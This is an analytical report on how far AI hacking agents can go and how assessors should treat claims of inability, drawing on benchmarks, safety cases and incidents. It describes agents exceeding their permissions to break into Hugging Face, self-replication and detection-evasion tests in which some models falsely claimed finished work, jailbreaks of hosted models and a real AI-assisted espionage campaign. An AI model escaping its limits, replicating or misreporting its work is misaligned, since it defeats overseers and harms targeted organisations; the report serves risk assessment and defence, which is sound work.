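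The second finding seems to conflict with AISI's, since the same model solved Zero Energy 11 times. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards for a hardened target. AISI's network lacked some protections, ran software without the latest updates, and gave the models a better starting position than planned. Different budgets could also explain part of the conflict, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy.

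OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had judged every model up to GPT-5.6 Sol to be below this level. Before releasing Astra, it said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

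*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is one of the few published tests of an attacking agent against an active defender. In one exercise on an undefended company network, the attacking agent took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. In other exercises, AI agents defended the network, and in at least one arrangement they stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. The models date from early 2026 or before, and both attackers and defenders have improved since, so the result may not predict who would win today. It does show that an agent's success on an undefended network can be a poor guide to how it would perform against active defenders.

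RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests should include active defenders. It adds a reason why tests that start from a clean network might underestimate the danger. In one case, an agent saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. A company that has only partly cleaned up after one intruder could therefore be cheaper for the next one to attack.

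Haigh also cautioned that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. This limit is untested, so defenders should not treat it as one that agents have tried and failed to pass. Irregular's evasion scores are closer to a real test, but they compare only two models.

### Evidence from real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002. A skilled team had built software around an AI model and used it to gather information about targets, develop attack code, plan how to move through networks and handle data. According to Irregular, people still chose the targets, checked the model's work and made the key decisions. The model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist or misdescribed what it had found.

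Irregular saw the case as consistent with its tests, in which models gave useful help with individual steps but were not robust enough to run a campaign alone. The model's errors support that reading, because a false report of success in a live network can misdirect the whole operation, whereas a wrong answer in a capture-the-flag puzzle only fails to score. The division of labour between people and the model is weaker evidence, because a spy agency would want people to choose its targets however capable its software was.

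Later incidents are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an "AI-powered hack". Those descriptions could cover anything from a criminal who got help with a script to an agent that worked alone, so they don't establish whether autonomous agents have passed the limits Irregular described in 2025.

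Attackers might lag behind the tests for practical reasons. Mathur quotes AISI's researchers, who point out that commercial models have safeguards and monitoring, and that an attacker must first get into the network and then avoid or outrun its defenders. An operator also has little reason to remove the last human from a campaign that already works.

### Reading the record

The table lists the main limits with the explanation offered at the time and the next relevant result.

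| When | Reported limit | Explanation offered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2025 | Near-zero scores on Irregular's hardest tasks | By implication, weaker reasoning, training data and scaffolds | About 60% by late autumn 2025 |
| Late 2025 | No fully autonomous intrusions (Irregular) | Poor planning, memory and recovery from errors | Irregular later said models could chain tasks into full operations |
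| February 2026 | No complete attack chain (Liu and colleagues) | Poor long-range planning and loss of context | Mythos Preview completed a longer chain, on a different test, in April |
| February 2026 | No success against firewalls (Liu and colleagues) | Inability to find ways round strong defences | In doubt from the start, because the scores suggest some success |
| March 2026 | At most 22 of 32 steps on The Last Ones (AISI) | Partly budget, as results were still rising at 100 million tokens | Completed in April |
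| March and April 2026 | Cooling Tower unsolved (AISI) | Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT systems | Completed by a newer version of the model by May |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 stalls partway through The Last Ones (AISI) | Unclear | AISI planned to test another open-weight model, Kimi K3 |
| Before December 2026 | No 2026 model expected to solve Zero Energy (Engadget) | Stronger security and no planted route | Solved the first time AISI used it |
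| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra no better at evasion and unsuccessful against fully hardened targets (Irregular) | — | Still standing |

These explanations describe tendencies, such as losing track of a plan, that later models showed to a lesser degree. None of them is a limit on what a transformer can compute. Of the limits from early 2026, the 22-step record lasted about a month and Cooling Tower about two. An organisation that reviews its risks once a year could have relied on either limit for most of a year after it had failed. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget.

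The record still does not show that models will exceed every remaining limit. Models clearly exceeded six of the limits in the table, but versions of a single model, Mythos Preview, account for three of those, so the record is closer to a few large jumps than to six independent failures. Testers also prefer tasks just beyond what current models can do, because a test that every model fails completely cannot distinguish between them. Those are the first tasks models complete when they improve even slightly.

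AISI said in December that there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. That is a fair summary of its own results, but they come from networks where agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. An agent gets far fewer tries against a defender who responds to the first alarm, so progress against defended networks could be slower.

Evasion is the obvious skill to check for a limit of this kind, because GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor scored within one percentage point of each other on it, while GPT-6 Astra improved in the other two skills for which Irregular gives scores. The small difference could reflect a lasting difficulty, too little training in evasion, or a test that penalises both models for the same few tasks. Scores on Irregular's hardest tasks also stayed flat for a long time, until the second half of 2025.

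## What limits an agent's operations besides its skill?

An agent that can take over a simulated network still needs a computer to run on, someone to pay for it, and a real target that doesn't notice it in time. These requirements limit what the agent can accomplish. A more skilled agent might overcome some of them, for example by earning the money itself or hiding from defenders, but others would remain. Before relying on such a limit, an assessor has to ask whether greater skill could remove it.

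### An agent that supplies its own needs

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen et al., 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers an agent that could remove most of these limits by itself. It defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) as an AI system that can start and carry out whole cyber operations without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. A HACCA must at least match ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million.

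A HACCA would need two sets of capabilities. Its offensive capabilities would let it attack well-defended networks in many stages over weeks or longer. Its operational capabilities would keep the operation itself going. Ee and colleagues expect it to use five tactics:

- setting up and running the computers and software it needs
- coordinating many copies of itself
- obtaining computing power and money
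- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving its own capabilities

In the last tactic, the agent improves its own capabilities during the operation, so a defence that stops it this week might not stop it next week. The examples are running more copies of itself and improving its scaffold. Experiments with self-modifying agents support the idea that an agent can improve its scaffold, but mostly on tasks that a computer can check quickly. Running more copies doesn't make any one copy more skilled, and each copy needs computing power that someone has to pay for or steal.

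For their forecast, Ee and colleagues assume that a HACCA needs a time horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, at a 50 per cent success rate. They then extend past trends:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(192 / current horizon in hours)

On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, and horizons were doubling about every seven months, which gives a projected date of late 2028. On AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and was doubling about every eight months, which gives a projected date in the second quarter of 2030.

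Ee and colleagues call this a suggestive sketch, and the dates are very sensitive to the inputs. With the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI adopted in February 2026, the second calculation gives an earlier date, spring 2028, though the combination is rough because AISI measured that trend at 80 per cent success. Requiring 80 per cent reliability moves the first date from late 2028 to mid-2030, because GPT-5.2's horizon at that success rate was only 55 minutes. Ee and colleagues also point out that the tests leave out some necessary skills, such as staying hidden over a long operation, and that a HACCA would not be possible until the slowest-improving necessary skill was good enough.

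### Can an agent keep itself running?

AISI has tested some of the operational capabilities by measuring progress towards *self-replication*, in which an agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers. AISI's *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four parts: getting money or computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there when people try to regain control. Its benchmark has 20 groups of tasks, many of which use simulated versions of outside services.

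In the first results, the best model had a pass@10 above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when AISI used the hardest version of each. Pass@10 is a generous measure because it requires only one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of passing. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

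AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI still thought the models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete every stage in sequence undetected. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

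The scores are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at long tasks. They may also have been too low at the time. In the first round, AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refuse to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI's reason for caution still applies, because a high score on the same simplified tasks would not show whether a newer model could do them all undetected.

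### Computing power and money

The first *RepliBench* results suggest that a skilled agent could partly overcome this limit. Models could use cloud providers' websites, rent suitable machines and handle cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they always failed the kind of identity check that financial services require, and AISI thought this would keep them out of ordinary finance unless a person helped. AISI expected newer models to do better.

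This obstacle hardly exists for a criminal's agent, because the criminal can open the account. Several other limits in this field also hold back an agent acting alone much more than one with a human accomplice. But Ee and colleagues note that operators who set up the infrastructure themselves are easier to trace, which gives them a reason to hand more of the work to the agent.

Skill also reduces how much money an operation needs. After two weeks of work on a scaffold for cyber tasks, AISI got the same 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the $1 million in Ee and colleagues' definition would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at that price.

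Hacking can also pay for itself. Ee and colleagues cite an estimate that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptoassets in 2025. The estimate is evidence that skilled attackers can turn access into money, but it doesn't show that an agent could do so without human help.

### Access to a capable model

An attacker who uses a company's hosted model depends on a supplier that can watch the account and close it. According to an article in Just Security, the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign got round the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent and used it to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against roughly 30 targets, despite the risk of exposure. Anthropic detected the campaign.

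Safeguards on hosted models slow attackers. By December 2025, AISI had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well, and AISI usually found it easier to get models to comply with other kinds of forbidden request.

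Attackers can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, and the cost of building a model with a given level of skill has fallen quickly. AISI therefore values strong safeguards on the best models mainly because they delay attackers. It calls the period between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it the "adaptation buffer".

That period may be short. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

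A more skilled agent could escape its supplier's control only by obtaining a capable model's weights and hardware to run them on. In the first *RepliBench* tests, models struggled to get weights out of systems with the more realistic protections. It would be easier for the agent's human operator to wait for someone to publish a good enough model.

### Permissions and other boundaries

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their test environment during internal security evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had no permission to do this, but lacking permission does not make an agent unable to act.

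Whether an operator's boundary counts as a capability bound depends on how the operator enforces it. An instruction to attack only certain machines affects the agent's propensity. The instruction may work very well, but it doesn't change what the agent could do if the agent ignored it.

An access control that blocks a connection removes an affordance. It limits what Sharkey and colleagues call the agent's contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do with its present access. If the agent has the skill to get past the control, anything it could then do is still among its reachable capabilities. The boundary therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, and an assessor needs to test it again with each stronger model.

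How well physical separation contains an agent depends less on the agent's skill, because a computer with no network connection has no software barrier for the agent to defeat. A person could still connect the computer by mistake or because the agent persuaded them to.

An assessor can list any of these boundaries as a condition for a capability ceiling to hold. But the boundaries only help when an agent's operator wants it to stay within them. An attacker who runs his own agent decides what it may do, and has no reason to forbid it from breaking into systems.

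### Hardened and unfamiliar targets

Skill relaxes this limit more directly than any other, because how hard a target is depends on who is attacking it. Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the two models that came after it.

Many targets are not hardened. Ee and colleagues describe regional utilities and healthcare providers as "trailing-edge" organisations that have struggled to adopt even today's best practices. Agents that fail against fully hardened systems may still succeed against a hospital that can't afford to build one.

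An agent cannot have learned in training how a particular company arranged its machines, so it has to explore an unfamiliar network to find out. The experiments that OpenAI's models designed on Zero Energy's secured services suggest that more skilled agents explore better. But exploring a real network takes time and may set off alarms, and Ee and colleagues point out that some steps effectively allow only one attempt.

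### Detection

Ee and colleagues expect a HACCA to vary its behaviour so that defenders don't recognise its attacks or link them to one another. The best available measurement gives this forecast little support so far, because GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks.

Tests against active defenders would provide better evidence, but RAND says they are significantly more complex and costly than ordinary tests, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that one security team catches within an hour might go unnoticed by another for a month, so a limit measured against one team may not apply to the other.

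Operating at a large scale may make an agent easier to detect. Ee and colleagues imagine a deployment doing the work of hundreds or thousands of people at once. That much activity gives defenders more to notice, and if copies of the agent share methods or infrastructure, finding one may expose others. Ee and colleagues suggest sharing information about attacks by agents and setting up decoy systems for the agents to find, but they describe their proposals as unvalidated starting points.

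### How fast the target lets an attacker work

Software can act in seconds, but an intrusion also has to wait for the target. Ee and colleagues collected averages for past intrusions from security companies and other published accounts:

| Part of an intrusion | Typical time |
|---|---|
| From the first machine to another | 48 minutes |
| From entry to an attempt at control of the whole network | 11 hours |
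| From entry to stolen data | 3 days |
| From entry to ransomware | 4 days |
| Whole campaign, including preparation | Months to years |

These averages don't separate the attackers' own work from waiting. Suppose an intrusion takes ten days, eight of work and two of waiting for an employee to log in or a weekly process to run. An agent that does the work 100 times as fast will still need just over two days. A more skilled agent might find a route that involves less waiting, but it can't make the employee log in earlier. It might also work slowly, because a sudden burst of activity is easier to notice.

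In practice, a faster agent could save a lot of time, since planning, reconnaissance and developing attack code tend to take up most of a campaign. Some spying campaigns, though, last for months because the spies want to keep reading their victims' messages, and a faster agent would have no reason to leave sooner.

Defenders are slow too. If a security team needs an hour to investigate an alert, an attacker who reaches a second machine in 48 minutes gets there before the investigation ends. A faster agent would increase that lead unless defenders automated more of their response.

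### Should defenders limit power instead of capability?

Most of these limits are outside the model, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people should concentrate their efforts there. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They are responding to the argument that growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that more power leads to a loss of control.

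Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping power from very capable systems, and so try to ensure that powerful systems won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to intervene earlier, by limiting the power that systems get. They would give each system only the access its task requires, which security engineers call *least privilege*. They would also monitor systems, make their actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop them when they cross a safety threshold.

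On misuse, they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, because that information is in the attacker's software. They conclude that the main defences have to be at the target, such as email filters and protections built into browsers and operating systems. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that the risks arise when someone deploys the technology.

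Critics doubt that people can separate capability from power so easily. In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre predicts that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of giving it to its users. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but allows that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

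The distinction between capability and power is especially hard to apply to hacking, where capability is one of the main ways to acquire power. A hacking agent's skill consists largely of getting access that nobody granted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant a system more power only after it has proved reliable in less important work, which is a reasonable account of how a bank might adopt an AI assistant but not of how a hacking agent gains access. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although Ee and colleagues think states are the most likely to use HACCAs first.

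Their advice about targets still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation. A hospital that gives each staff account access to only a few systems limits the damage from a stolen account, whether the thief is a person or a program. But the hospital still has to judge how long those internal barriers would hold, which requires knowing how skilled the intruder might be.

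## How should a threat assessment use the claim that an agent cannot do something?

A hospital deciding how much to spend on internal barriers may hear from an adviser that no AI agent can yet get past them. This is an *inability argument*, which holds that a system is safe because it could not do the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers have often relied on this argument when releasing models, though they have not always stated it. Whether the hospital should rely on it depends on how the adviser reached that conclusion and what has changed since.

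### The argument step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full how the argument applies to hacking. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A month before the hacking template, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a simpler version, in which a developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that its model crosses none of them.

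The template has five main steps:

1. The developer chooses a harmful outcome and specifies an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. It picks *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and should predict success at the real thing. Here they are capture-the-flag puzzles. It finds out how people of different skill levels score on them, and sets the danger threshold at the score of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up from the attacker.
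3. It elicits the model's abilities as thoroughly as the assumed attacker could, using prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning.
4. It observes that the model, or a person using it, scores below the threshold.
5. It infers that the model cannot cause the harm.

Developers test models on the easiest attacks first, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for models than for people, because models' skills are uneven. GPT-6 Astra solved every exploitation task that Irregular set but only about half the evasion tasks.

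Goemans and colleagues list several *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a step. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to use for fine-tuning. For the last two, they suggest a conservative threshold, so that the model would not become dangerous if an attacker improved it moderately.

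The second step is hard to check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that results on proxy tasks do not always predict what happens in real situations. It suggests that researchers show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, before applying it to different ones. An R² of 0.25 means the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variation in the results, which is a low standard for ruling out an attack on a power station.

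The template also leaves a gap, because nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For those attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They considered only models that help human attackers, because in 2024 they regarded autonomous attacks as speculative. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also cover factors such as the developer's safety culture.

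### What can change after the test

Even if the developer did everything properly and the model failed, the inference in the fifth step assumes that an attacker will use roughly the system the developer tested.

| What changes | Assumption that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A longer run would have failed too | Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only between 10 and 50 million tokens |
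| Scaffold | The testers found nearly the best set-up | An evolved scaffold raised the same model's score on software repairs from 20% to 50% |
| Weights | The attacker's model is the one tested | A model that failed all 100 test problems in a new programming language solved nearly all of them after further training |
| Target | The proxy tasks resemble the real target | Most cyber ranges have no defenders, and a real firm may have older, weaker equipment |

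Such changes need not cost much, since the Princeton team improved its hacking agent substantially for less than $36.

Goemans and colleagues say that testers should ideally keep working on elicitation until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. The result therefore depends on when the test was done, because a tester can meet this standard in March and still miss a technique published in April. Goemans and colleagues also leave the token budget, which mattered less in 2024, off their list of elicitation methods.

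*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk.

### What zero successes show

Even if nothing changes, a run of failures leaves room for a success rate that matters. Suppose a tester makes 20 independent attempts at a simulated attack and all of them fail. If the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is no higher than 14 per cent. For n failures and no successes, the limit is

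highest rate not excluded = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

A much lower rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. An agent with a true success rate of 2 per cent will fail all 20 attempts in about two-thirds of such tests. Over 100 independent attempts, the same agent succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

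The table shows the worst case that each test result leaves open for an attacker who gets 100 attempts.

| Failures in the test, with no success | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker has less than a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. This is expensive for difficult tests. At $429 per run, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $1.3 million.

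The calculation holds only if the attacker's attempts are like the tester's. It understates the danger if the attacker allows longer runs, and overstates it if the target locks out intruders or alerts a security team. It also leaves out how far each failed run got. Twenty runs that all stall at the first step are better evidence of inability than twenty that stop one step short of the goal.

### How a published inability case fared

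In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers do not share. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and some awareness of its own situation. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

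*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. A direct argument relies on tests of the dangerous act itself. An indirect one relies on tests of a skill that the act supposedly requires, so it needs the extra premise that the skill is necessary.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google's case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise Google for stating its argument unusually clearly but dispute that premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a mistaken software release by the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents that nobody was trying to hide, but a hostile change made through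 the same channels could have done as much damage without exceptional stealth.

The same weakness affects the common argument that hacking agents cannot carry out a serious intrusion because they plan badly over long periods. That may be true of a slow spying campaign, but it is weak evidence about an attack that takes an hour.

The reviewers also found that the case did not define the system. It did not specify whether "the model" included a scaffold, long-term memory or tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify how long the conclusion would hold or what behaviour would invalidate it. That matters because the case relied on the models lacking some abilities that Google has commercial reasons to give them, such as awareness of their situation.

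*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks Google's case so that it depends mainly on safeguards. It finds that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument on its own, and says there are strong reasons to remove that argument altogether. One problem was that the human scores used for comparison were so noisy that the comparison reversed on two of the five tasks.

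### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a *capability threshold*. A model below the threshold is, in effect, the subject of an inability argument. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, collects the thresholds for hacking as they stood in January 2026. Four of them, in summary, were:

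| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | A system can take over a fully patched, corporate-scale network automatically |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |

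None of these definitions gives a token budget or a number of attempts. The Frontier Model Forum admits that words such as "significant" leave much to each developer's judgement, and that there is no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art security. It also notes that the frameworks mostly concern help for unskilled attackers and generally do not discuss what highly skilled groups could do with a model.

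OpenAI's ratings show how a developer can use a threshold when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold but expected later models to reach it soon. According to TechInformed, scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen in a few months from 27 per cent with GPT-5 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI decided to plan and test as if each new model could reach High.

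In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, its set of whole operations, and the model completed none. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative position that can follow from "canary thresholds", which are early-warning results that indicate a possible danger without proving it.

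OpenAI returned to an inability argument for the GPT-5.6 models. It rated them below Critical, its highest level, and reported that the two stronger models, when tested, could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. A model rated below Critical can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that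 the model's training data may have included the answers, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and made working attacks from them.

A "cannot rule out" standard shifts the burden of proof to showing that a dangerous ability is absent. OpenAI added safeguards when it lacked good evidence of that absence, whereas a developer that waits for proof of the ability will add them late. The standard produces an occasional false alarm, and GPT-5.3-Codex may have been one. In Astra's case, further testing supported the suspicion within a month.

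OpenAI then released Astra anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the decision on strengthened protections. The company had therefore replaced an inability argument with what safety researchers call a *control* argument, the claim that the model could do harm but the safeguards will prevent it. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was evaluating both the model and its safeguards at each stage from training to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

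The EU's code of practice deals with a different weak point, the quality of elicitation. Its requirement that testers match the abilities of likely attackers is hard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for elicitation because the framework listed prompts, fine-tuning and tools but did not connect them to what attackers would try.

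### National assessments

Governments face the same problem when they advise people who will never test a model. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to treat analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This cutoff is crude because it ignores how careful an analysis was.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) gives no upper limit on what agents can do. It says that agents let attackers do work that normally takes teams of sophisticated hackers, and reports that some researchers doubt whether the GTG-1002 espionage campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. It does not say which models or test results would change this assessment. It asks Congress to consider whether to make mandatory the tests that some companies voluntarily run with a government centre before release. Mandatory testing would give later assessments more evidence.

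In July, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning, keeping track of a changing situation and recovering from errors. They treated these weaknesses as temporary and urged the EU to adapt within years, not decades. But they described the weaknesses in their introduction without naming a model or test, so a reader in December would have had to work out whether the Zero Energy results had made the description outdated.

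### Three ways to set a ceiling

An assessor who adopts a *fixed ceiling* writes that agents cannot do X and removes X from the threat model. This takes little effort and lets defenders concentrate on other things, but nothing prompts anyone to recheck the claim, and several of the limits that testers reported in early 2026 lasted only a month or two.

With *no ceiling*, the assessor assumes that agents can do anything. This assumption avoids nasty surprises, but it's false of today's models. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real systems. That is far more than the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but Astra still failed the other 140.

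A *conditional ceiling* names the model, scaffold, tools, budget, target and expiry date. In February 2026 the team at Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that no agent had completed its longest attack chain, and blamed weak planning. A busy reader might summarise this as "AI agents cannot carry out a complete attack". The evidence supports something narrower:

> In tests published in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all five attempts to chain three known flaws across two simulated networks. It used the testers' scaffold and tools and had at most 150 steps per attempt. The result does not cover stronger models, fine-tuned versions or longer runs. Assessors should repeat the tests by May 2026, or earlier if the model, scaffold, tools or step limit changes.

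A reader can see the weaknesses of the longer version. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. A reader can also question the low step limit and the choice of model. In April, before the suggested retest, Mythos Preview completed a longer chain on a different test.

The three months in this example are a judgement, but trends can help with the choice. For a claim about the best available models, an assessor can adapt the formula that Ee and colleagues used in their forecast:

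time until the claim is doubtful = doubling time × log₂(length of the attack / current time horizon)

If an attack would take an expert 16 hours and the best models' horizon is 4 hours, the horizon has to double twice. That would take about nine months at AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, or six months at three months per doubling, the rough figure for larger budgets. A prudent assessor would set the date even earlier, because recent models have exceeded the trend.

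A claim that a single model with frozen weights cannot do something goes out of date when people find better ways to use that model, or when longer runs become cheap enough for the attacker in question. The release of a better model does not by itself make the claim doubtful.

Some events, most clearly a change in the model's weights, should prompt a new test before the expiry date. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol but evaluated hacking ability again before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work. Results for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, show why retesting is worthwhile. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian summary of OpenAI's safety report, says that GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, compared with eight for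 Astra, the model it came from. On FrontierCyber it solved slightly fewer challenges than Astra, and none of the 15 hardest, so the specialised version was not better at everything.

Other triggers are a better scaffold, a sharp fall in the price of tokens, and a real intrusion that contradicts the claim. A near miss, such as a failed run that gets much further than any before it, should also count, and so should a change in the attacker's starting point. Mathur reports that AISI plans to run future versions of Zero Energy from both inside and outside the network. A result from one starting point would not settle what an agent can do from the other.

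### The objection that assuming no ceiling explains nothing

People object to unlimited threat models with good reason. If an assessor assumes that agents can do anything, an agent's failure in a test can't count against that assumption, and the assumption doesn't help the assessor choose between defences. A hospital might leave old staff accounts open while it buys protection against an agent that invents entirely new attacks.

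In a related complaint, Mayoral-Vilches argues that security companies' exaggerated claims of autonomy lead customers to reduce human oversight when they most need it. His concern is with tools that defenders buy, but exaggeration about attackers could do similar harm by convincing people that ordinary precautions are pointless.

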